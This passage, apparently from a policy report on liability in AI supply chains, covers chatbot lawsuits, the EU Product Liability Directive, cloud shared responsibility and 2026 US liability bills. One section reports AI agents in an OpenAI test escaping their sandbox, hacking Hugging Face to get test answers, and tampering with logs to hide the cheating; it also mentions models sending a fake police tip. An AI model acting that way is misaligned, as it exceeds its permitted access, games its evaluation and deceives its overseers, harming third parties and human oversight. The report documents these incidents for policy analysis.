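The second route could also discourage suppliers from helping their customers. A developer that works with customers to test and adapt its model looks more like a participant in the integration than one that only sells access. Its safety research may also serve as evidence of what it knew. Sayidali suggests that suppliers require certain filters or safety tests before a customer can use their model in a consumer product. This would protect users, but an injured person's lawyer could cite the requirement as evidence of the supplier's involvement.

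The case ended before these arguments reached trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No appeals court had reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

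In May 2026, Google asked a California court to dismiss another suit over a suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). If courts accept that argument, it will matter much less who supplied the components.

Supplier liability can determine whether an injured person gets any money. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A family with a new claim against the company would have to compete with its other creditors.

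### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU will soon apply a clearer rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that companies market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must implement it in national law. It imposes strict liability for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination, so applicants like those in the Workday case could not use it.

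The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its introductory recitals add that this includes software that runs in the cloud and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. European courts therefore need not repeat the American dispute over whether an app is a product. But the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, so a company might still argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information rather than faulty software.

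A component can be physical or digital. Its maker is liable if the component is defective and made the product defective, and if the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The two companies need not have worked closely together, and there is no counterpart to the second American route. In a case like Garcia's, a European court would ask whether Google had made a defective component, and the loan and the rehired founders would matter much less.

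The same rule may cover cloud platforms. The definition of a component includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, although the recitals exclude internet access. Running the model for the clinic's assistant could be such a service, but the platform would be liable only if its service was defective.

The maker of a defective component can escape liability by proving that the product's defect came from the product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. The developer of the clinic's model could therefore blame the instruction to be friendly. The outcome might be the same as in America, but in the EU the developer would have to prove this defense, and it may never have seen the software firm's instructions.

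Several other rules make it difficult for the software firm to avoid liability:

- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and courts must consider foreseeable use, including the likely behavior of children. A note saying "not for medical advice" would give the firm little protection.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arrive with later software updates if it supplies the updates or agrees to them. The firm could be liable after the developer silently replaces the model.
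- A company that shares free and open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

### Who pays when several companies are liable

Companies liable for the same harm are liable "jointly and severally", which means the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards the clinic's patient €200,000 and finds both the model and the assistant defective. The software firm has only €50,000, so the patient collects the other €150,000 from the developer. If national law made the developer responsible for 30 percent, or €60,000, it could try to recover the remaining €90,000 from the firm. The developer, rather than the patient, therefore bears the risk that the firm is insolvent. If the model was not defective, the patient has no such claim against the developer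 and may never receive the €150,000.

A contract cannot reduce what a company owes the injured person, but it can affect how companies divide the cost afterwards. Under the directive, a manufacturer can agree not to seek repayment from a small software company that supplied a component. Legislators evidently expected suppliers to be small and manufacturers to be large. In an AI supply chain, the supplier is often a very large company, and the directive has no equivalent protection for a small integrator. National law will determine how far a large developer can use its standard terms to pass the cost back to the integrator.

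### Evidence and presumptions

The patient must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company she is suing to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents that the company has to compile for the purpose. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

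The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. One example in the recitals is a product that lacks legally required logging. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, violating them could therefore help an injured person's case. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

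Another presumption covers cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The patient then need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would give her better access to evidence than the Workday applicants have had, but the directive requires disclosure only from the company she sues. To get the developer's test results, she may have to sue the developer too, which requires knowing whose model answered her. Courts must also consider the need to protect confidential information, including legally privileged documents, so a company that has its lawyers run its safety tests might be able to keep the results secret in Europe too.

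### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The revised directive covers manufacturers, component makers and certain sellers, but a deployer is usually none of these. If the patient blames the clinic for leaving the assistant unattended at night, she must rely on national law and prove that the clinic was at fault and that this caused her injury.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused what the AI system did. The proposal would have helped with harms that product liability does not cover, including discrimination, but claimants would still have had to establish fault.

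The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered parts of the subject. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, answers that its fines punish companies without compensating victims, and that people still face the old difficulties in proving fault and causation.

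Socialist and Green members of the Parliament want new liability rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. That would go beyond the Product Liability Directive, which applies only once a company has marketed a product or put it into service. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a large developer's experiments cause harm. Businesses cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive.

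Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament who led work on the amendments to the AI Act, opposes new rules and says the Act is enough. But Axel Voss, a German conservative from the same political camp, has proposed liability requirements as part of an international inspection system for AI.

Garcia spoke at the Parliament in November 2026, at the liberal group Renew Europe's seminar on chatbots and children. When the Commission withdrew the directive, it said it would assess whether a new proposal was warranted, according to Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). Any new proposal would need the support of national governments, whose reluctance stopped the first one.

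## Capital One and the cloud: the shared responsibility model

Courts and legislators are still working out when a technology supplier must pay for harm, but cloud platforms have long used contracts to decide which company must prevent a failure. Under the "shared responsibility model", the platform secures the infrastructure and the customer secures whatever it configures and runs there. In 2019, the American bank Capital One suffered a breach after making a mistake in the part it was responsible for securing. Platforms now apply the same model to AI systems that other companies have trained.

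### Where the line falls

Capital One used Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS protects its buildings, its physical machines and the software that divides each machine among customers. A customer that rents a machine must update the operating system, maintain its own applications and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* calls AWS's share security "of the cloud" and the customer's share security "in the cloud".

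A customer is responsible for less of the security when it buys a more complete product. If the clinic's software firm rented machines and ran an open-weight model on them, it would have to secure nearly everything above the hardware, including the model and its filters. The firm in the example pays for access to a model that the platform runs, so the platform looks after the machines and the software that runs the model. If the firm resold a finished assistant, the assistant's vendor would maintain the application too. Microsoft publishes a version of this scale for AI, and it expects every customer, whichever product it buys, to control who has access, set rules for using AI and train its staff.

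The AI version of the shared responsibility model is vague about duties that the provider and customer share. Installing an update has one obvious owner, but Microsoft says that when it runs the AI platform it "shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning, and integration". A customer can't tell from that wording who must test its instructions together with the model. The industry group CoSAI (2026) has proposed a five-layer framework that treats the model's supply chain as a separate layer.

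### The breach and its cost to the bank

Capital One was among the first financial companies to publicly promote its move to the cloud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Capital One to Pay $80 Million Penalty Over Hack in OCC Accord*. In July 2019 it announced that an intruder had copied the personal information of credit card customers and applicants. ORX, an association that tracks operational risk at banks, says the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

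The intruder, Paige Thompson, was a former Amazon engineer, and a jury convicted her in 2022. She exploited two mistakes by the bank. First, the bank had misconfigured a firewall on one of its rented machines, so it passed on requests from outside. Thompson used it to reach AWS's metadata service, an internal address from which a rented machine can obtain temporary credentials. Second, the bank had given that machine's credentials much wider permissions than a firewall needs, so she could use them to list and copy files in the bank's storage. Under the shared responsibility model, the bank was responsible for both the firewall settings and the permissions.

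In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved major operations to the cloud, and for correcting the problems too slowly (OCC, 2020). The Associated Press reported that these failures began in 2015 and that the bank's internal auditors missed "numerous weaknesses" (*Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach*, Fortune, 2020). Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fine was the OCC's first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020).

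The OCC's reasoning applies to more than one bad firewall setting, because it treated moving to the cloud as a decision that the bank had to be competent to make. By that standard, the clinic would have to ask what could go wrong with a night-time assistant before switching it on, even though another company built it.

People affected by the breach sued both Capital One and Amazon. Capital One agreed in 2021 to settle for $190 million, less than two dollars for each affected American.

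### Amazon's default settings

In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon's part in the breach. Thompson had used server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into sending requests for the attacker. The senators argued that security experts had known about this technique for years, and that Google and Microsoft had protected their metadata services against it while Amazon had not. Amazon answered that the bank's misconfigured firewall caused the breach, and that permissions probably broader than the bank intended made it worse.

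Both accounts can be true. The bank's mistakes let Thompson in, and a safer metadata service would probably have made those mistakes harmless. Prosecutors said she had scanned AWS for accounts with similar weaknesses and taken data from more than 30 organizations, so many other customers had also misconfigured their accounts. In November 2019 AWS released a version of the metadata service that blocks most attacks of this kind, but it left the old version switched on because removing it would have broken some customers' software.

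There is little good evidence on how often customers cause cloud breaches. The widely repeated figure of 99 percent is a forecast. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2019 that customers would be at fault in that share of cloud security failures through 2025. Even a careful count would depend on how investigators classify wrong settings. If they treated every wrong setting as customer error, that would include Capital One's breach, and the count would not measure the effect of Amazon's default. To find out whether safer defaults prevent breaches, researchers would have to compare similar customers with and without those defaults, using records that the platforms hold.

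The main argument for safer defaults is therefore that one change can protect many firms. Suppose 100,000 firms use a service and one in 100 overlooks an unsafe setting, which leaves 1,000 firms exposed. A firm that checks its own settings can reduce that number by at most one. A platform that changes the default can protect most of the 1,000 at once, though it may disrupt firms that relied on the old setting.

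### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that gives companies access to AI models from Amazon and other developers, including Anthropic's Claude. AWS runs the models in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A customer that uses Claude on Bedrock has a contract with Anthropic as well as with AWS, because Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude there and sets its own terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

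The table shows how the published terms and documentation divide the work for Claude.

| Task | Who does it | What is left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the service | AWS | Securing its own application and accounts |
| Monitoring for abuse | AWS, by rules that differ between models | Agreeing to storage and possible human review for the newest models |
| Filtering | Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests | Adding any further filters |
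| Logging requests and answers | The customer | Turning logging on and storing the logs |
| Retiring old models | AWS sets the date and gives notice | Testing a replacement and moving to it |
| Responding to incidents | AWS for Bedrock itself | Everything on the customer's side |
| Judging whether answers suit the use | The customer | The whole task |

Logging is off by default, as AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains. A firm that turns it on gets the full request, the answer and the name of the model. But the feature doesn't log calls made through bedrock-mantle, one of Bedrock's two main access points, so a firm that uses bedrock-mantle has to build its own log. If the clinic's software firm had no log, it might be unable to find out what the assistant told the patient.

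Filtering is optional too. An AWS security blog says customers "can" add systems to check what users type. Microsoft's competing platform, Foundry, applies standard content filters by default to nearly all the text and image models it covers, though customers can change them. A general filter against violence or self-harm might still let through a friendly answer about ibuprofen.

The rules on model retirement are better for safety. In *Model lifecycle*, AWS promises six months' notice in most cases and 45 days in others for models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026. AWS doesn't move customers to a new model automatically, and requests to the old one fail after the final date, so a retired model can't be replaced by an untested one without the integrator's knowledge. But the integrator may have only 45 days to repeat its safety tests, and it can't fine-tune the old model once the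 notice period begins.

### What the contracts say about harm

AWS's service terms, as of May 2026, make the customer responsible for ensuring its use of AI services is legal. They allow the services to support healthcare, but AWS does not intend them to be used on their own for clinical decisions, and the customer bears any liability from such use. Anthropic's terms require the customer to evaluate whether answers suit its purpose "before using or sharing" them. An assistant that replies to patients at night shares each answer immediately, so the software firm could meet this requirement only by testing the assistant in advance or filtering its answers automatically. The firm must also warn users to check factual statements.

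Anthropic sells the model "as is" and limits what either side can recover from the other to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If the firm spent $500 a month on Claude, it could recover at most $6,000 from Anthropic under the contract, even if the patient won far more from the firm. The limit should not restrict the patient's own claim against Anthropic.

Both suppliers promise to defend customers against some lawsuits, but only those over intellectual property, not physical injury. Anthropic's promise covers Claude's answers and the data used to train it. AWS's promise covers a list of its own AI services and leaves out other companies' models. The customer must protect Anthropic against claims that arise from a breach of Anthropic's usage policy. The suppliers can reasonably argue for this split because Anthropic chose the training data and the customer chose the use. The argument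 is weaker when an injury results from how the model and the customer's instructions interact.

### Who reads the conversations

Responsibility for monitoring has shifted repeatedly since June 2026. With earlier Claude models on Bedrock, prompts and answers stayed inside AWS, and Anthropic never saw them. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, customers had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic for 30 days of storage and human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports.

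Anthropic gave its reasons in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Sophisticated attackers can split a task among many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each conversation and then discards it will miss the pattern. Monitoring can also reveal unusual activity under a legitimate customer's name when thieves have stolen the company's login details.

Securosis, a security research firm, criticized how AWS introduced the change. Customers had no warning, and anyone with the right key could change the setting for a whole account with one command. AWS had built a control that let a company block data sharing everywhere, but did not publish instructions for it at launch. AWS and Anthropic also differed on whether the stored data left AWS. Under the shared responsibility model, customers were responsible for the setting before their security staff knew it existed.

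Anthropic announced a new arrangement on September 1 after many regulated companies objected to the storage requirement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A day later, AWS removed its terms on sending content to Anthropic for abuse detection, according to *Change record CA-C-004805* (2026) from ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of contract changes. AWS now does the human review that Anthropic requires for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS shares no content with model developers. Customers still have to agree before they can use these models.

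How much AWS monitors now depends on the model. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what automated systems flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic, for automated analysis. It keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8. Varying the monitoring by model makes sense if the aim is to stop dangerous misuse of the strongest models, but a weaker model can give a patient bad advice just as easily.

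Anthropic's new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would move the review again. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems look for serious misuse, and any warnings go straight to the customer. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 companies, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Meanwhile, eligible customers can use Fable models on Bedrock without log storage until the end of 2026.

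The arrangement leaves the decision to people who know what their colleagues are supposed to be doing, which should help when a thief has stolen an employee's password. It protects less well when the customer itself misuses the model, because the warning goes to the wrongdoer. Anthropic may also learn less about how its models fail in real use.

An integrator that switches platforms may change who watches for abuse, even if it keeps the same model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic runs Claude on Foundry and reviews flagged content, even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft says it has not evaluated Anthropic's models and advises customers to run their own safety tests. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit who said that a large Dutch bank forbids Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data. AWS customers can also choose Claude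 Platform on AWS, a separate service in which Anthropic processes the content outside AWS.

### Duties that no company has

Abuse monitoring looks for users who break the rules. The clinic's patient broke none, so nothing in her conversation need have caught the attention of AWS or Anthropic. The software firm is responsible for what the assistant tells her, but nobody has to read its conversations for dangerous answers to innocent questions. AWS's AI terms and Anthropic's contract also leave out several duties that would help after such an answer:

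- The customer does not have to report the injury to AWS or Anthropic.
- Anthropic does not have to warn other customers if it learns that a model gives dangerous advice in ordinary use.
- Neither supplier has to give the customer safety test results or help it test the model with its own instructions.

Some of these gaps would close if the customer were building a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, which requires written agreements on information and technical help. For other products, the suppliers still have useful rights. AWS can ask what a customer is doing and suspend its access if it doesn't answer. Anthropic can request information to check compliance with its usage policy. AWS can also tell Anthropic about a customer's use of Claude, as long as it leaves out the content. Both companies could therefore learn somewhat more about what happens further down the supply chain, but the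 contracts don't require them to.

### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators also worry about many banks depending on the same few platforms. One failure could disrupt all of them, and no single bank could prevent it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, keeps each financial firm fully responsible for its obligations when it uses an outside supplier. It also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly.

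The supervisors first had to identify those suppliers. DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three European Supervisory Authorities collected this data, as described in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They could map the supply chain from contracts, whereas Cen and colleagues had to map the AI industry from public web pages. The authorities then considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, how much firms depended on it and how easily they could replace it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

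On November 18, 2025, the authorities designated 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists others that run data centers or sell specialist financial technology. Each supplier has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*.

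The lead overseer can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information faces daily fines of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using the supplier, but a bank that runs most of its systems on one platform could not leave quickly without disrupting service to its customers. This makes the threat less credible against the largest platforms. The suppliers have been supervised for only a year, which is too short to judge whether supervision prevents serious failures.

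DORA also covers only part of the AI supply chain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 19 suppliers, so when a European bank uses Claude through Bedrock, overseers directly supervise the platform but not the model developer. The law mainly aims to keep financial services secure and running. A model that stays online but gives customers bad financial advice could do serious harm without causing the kind of failure that DORA's overseers look for.

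## Who should pay for harm by AI: the American debate of 2026

A cloud contract binds only the companies that sign it, but an AI system can harm people who never bought or used it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. By then, Congress and the Trump administration were arguing about whether the developer of an AI agent, the organization that runs it, or both should pay for the damage it does.

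### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI said on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*.

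Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. He said they then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

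OpenAI admits that its AI agents carried out the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes much further, alleging that OpenAI:

- knew its experimental models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight,
- ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that AI agents had escaped,
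- misled the public about how safely it ran such tests,
- obstructed the state's investigation.

California has not yet proved these claims. It also says OpenAI has stated that the company lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing and that it learned of this attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

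The state is suing under its unfair competition law and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the community. It wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the alleged conduct. The case is therefore unlikely to settle what OpenAI owes Hugging Face. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued in September under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to bar OpenAI's AI agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit".

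### A supply chain of one company

OpenAI trained the models and ran the AI agents itself, so it cannot blame an integrator or a deployer. Other questions are still open to dispute, including how much care the law demands of a company that runs such a test. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that every major lab has the same problem, which suggests that it was no more careless than its competitors, but also that the risk was well known.

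The parties may also disagree about who should pay for prevention. Any potential victim can spend more on security, but California argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That seems fair here, because Hugging Face had no part in the test and could hardly fix a flaw that nobody had discovered.

The accountability horizon is less of a problem within a single company, but outsiders still can't see what happens inside the company. California says its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

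### Existing law or new law

Trump administration officials want courts to deal with harm by AI under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI will be safest if its makers are "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. He also said that the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, agrees with Bessent that liability would work better than new rules. One advantage of liability is that the government doesn't have to guess which precautions work, because companies that must pay for harm have a reason to find out.

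This approach works only if existing law makes someone pay. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent does something nobody wanted. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that current law may hold nobody liable when an AI agent does something a person could go to prison for. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might apply. Both can be right, because a negligence claim needs no proof of intent but fails if the company took reasonable care.

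Liability is harder to predict in a longer supply chain, because both the developer and the deployer shape what an AI agent does. In Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security says it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

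In addition to relying on lawsuits, the administration has made direct demands of developers. On October 9, shortly after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not specify what would happen to companies that failed to comply. Liability requires some duty to disclose, because people cannot sue over incidents they never hear about. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said at the September hearing that many incidents may never become public.

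### Bills to make developers and users liable

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the next day, is narrower. Shortly before the announcement, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness is harder to prove than a failure to take sensible precautions, because a company is reckless only if it knowingly ignores a serious risk. Under either standard, a developer would pay for harm by its AI agents only if it was at fault.

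Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further. Her draft CLAIM Act, released in October, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The bill aims to make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Ohm also supports such strict liability when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack might not qualify, since it apparently injured nobody and a company that hosts AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. Attorneys general and private parties could then sue over a defective design or a failure to warn.

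Under strict liability, an injured person would not have to identify the precaution that a developer should have taken, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence. The developer would also pay for harm that reasonable precautions did not prevent, so it would have to consider whether a risky experiment was worth running. But a developer could also have to pay for damage caused mainly by a customer that removed the model's safeguards, and it might respond by keeping its best models to itself. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worried instead that restrictions would help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst. That is a reason to oppose liability only to the extent that liability would slow American companies down.

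### Duties fitted to each role

BSA, a trade group for software companies, wants lawmakers to give each company duties that match what it knows and can do. According to BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, model developers can describe problems that come from a model's design and training, while deployers are generally best placed to arrange human oversight, review the model's outputs and receive complaints. BSA compares this division of duties to privacy laws, which distinguish a company that decides how to use personal data from a contractor that handles the data on its instructions.

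For the clinic's appointment assistant, this approach could require the model developer to describe known problems with medical answers and the software firm to take responsibility for instructing the assistant to be friendly. The clinic would have someone review the overnight conversations, which neither the EU AI Act nor the cloud contracts require.

The weakness of BSA's proposal is that it treats what each company knows as fixed by its place in the chain and does not require companies to share that knowledge. It also doesn't make anyone responsible for testing the model together with the integrator's instructions, or determine who pays if every company does its part and the combined system still hurts someone. The privacy comparison is also imperfect, because a data contractor acts on its client's instructions, whereas a model developer makes many decisions about the model's behavior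 before any client uses it.

Many software companies sell AI products to other businesses and would benefit from a rule that makes those customers responsible for monitoring use.

### The company that puts the AI agent to work

Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. They discuss a June 2026 ruling in which a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search engine. The summaries had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). The court rejected the defense that users can check the facts themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It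 Legally Liable*, 2026).

The ruling offers limited guidance on longer supply chains because Google both develops the model and publishes the summaries, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. A 2024 Canadian decision fits the argument better. Air Canada's chatbot had promised a passenger a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The passenger won without having to identify who had built the chatbot.

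Schneier and Sanders also compare AI with employees. A company is liable if writers it hires publish something defamatory, so excusing the company when it uses AI would reward it for replacing the writers. This is a strong argument against excusing deployers but a weaker one for making them pay alone, because an employer can train its writers, while a deployer usually had no part in training the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that an AI agent built by another company may tolerate risks that its user would not, and that such differences are hard to detect or correct. It adds that responsibility for human agents and machines is not absolute either, but depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took.

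It can also be unclear who the deployer is. Visa and OpenAI plan to build personal AI agents that make purchases for customers. The customer sets the agent to work, so the rule might make the customer responsible for an unwanted purchase. Yet Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility.

They acknowledge that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second, based on an error rate of 10 percent and five trillion searches a year. The figure is too high if many searches produce no summary, and only errors that damage someone's reputation or cause other legally recognized harm would lead to liability.

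### The cheapest cost avoider

These proposals would also give companies different reasons to prevent harm. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider".

Suppose an AI product causes an expected harm of 100. The developer can spend 10 on safer training, which removes 60 of the harm. The deployer can spend 12 on supervision, which removes 30. The total cost to society is the money spent on precautions plus the harm that remains:

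Neither company acts: 100

Only the deployer acts: 12 + (100 − 30) = 82

Only the developer acts: 10 + (100 − 60) = 50

Both companies act: 10 + 12 + (100 − 60 − 30) = 32

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider because it removes 6 units of harm for each unit it spends, compared with 2.5 for the deployer. If the law could make only one company pay, it should be the developer, but the best result requires both to act.

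The table shows what happens under different rules if each company knows these figures, cares only about its own costs and can't make a deal with the other.

| Liability rule | Who takes precautions | Total cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Nobody is liable | Neither | 100 | The injured |
| The deployer pays for all harm | Deployer | 82 | Deployer |
| The developer pays for all harm | Developer | 50 | Developer |
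| Each pays half | Both | 32 | Both companies |
| Each pays only if careless | Both | 32 | The injured |

An even split works because each company saves more than it spends on precautions. The developer spends 10 to avoid 30, and the deployer spends 12 to avoid 15. An uneven split also works if the developer's share stays between about 17 and 60 percent. Above 60 percent, the deployer saves less than 12 and stops supervising. Below about 17 percent, the developer saves less than 10 and stops taking its own precaution.

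If companies pay for harm only when they are careless, both take precautions to avoid liability. A court will usually find a company careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The injured then bear the remaining harm of 10, because neither company was careless.

Trahan's draft comes closest to making the developer pay for all harm. The total would be 82 under the rule that Schneier and Sanders favor if the deployer couldn't pass any of its costs to the developer. It could be 32 under existing negligence law, or under BSA's duties if someone enforced them. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the total depends on the standard of fault. If a company is liable only when reckless, it may be able to skip a sensible precaution, and the total could be as high as 100.

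The calculation also explains why fewer questions arise when one company both develops and runs an AI agent. If OpenAI controls both precautions and must pay for all the harm, it has reason to take both and reach 32. The main question is then whether the law requires OpenAI to pay for all the harm.

These results depend on the example's figures, which assume that each precaution removes a fixed amount of harm. If the deployer's supervision removed 30 percent of the harm left after the developer had acted, it would remove 12, exactly what it costs. The total would be 50 with or without supervision, so making only the developer liable would do just as well.

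The cheapest cost avoider can also change with the type of harm. A developer can limit a model's hacking ability once for all its customers, which supports the two bills' focus on developers. In the clinic's case, the software firm could probably prevent the bad advice most cheaply by adding a simple filter. A law that holds the same company responsible for every kind of harm will sometimes hold the wrong one responsible.

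### Bargaining power

In theory, a contract could produce the best result even if the law made only one company liable. A liable deployer would gain 60 if the developer acted, so it should be willing to pay the developer 10 to do so. A liable developer could offer the deployer somewhat more than 12 for supervision that saves the developer 30.

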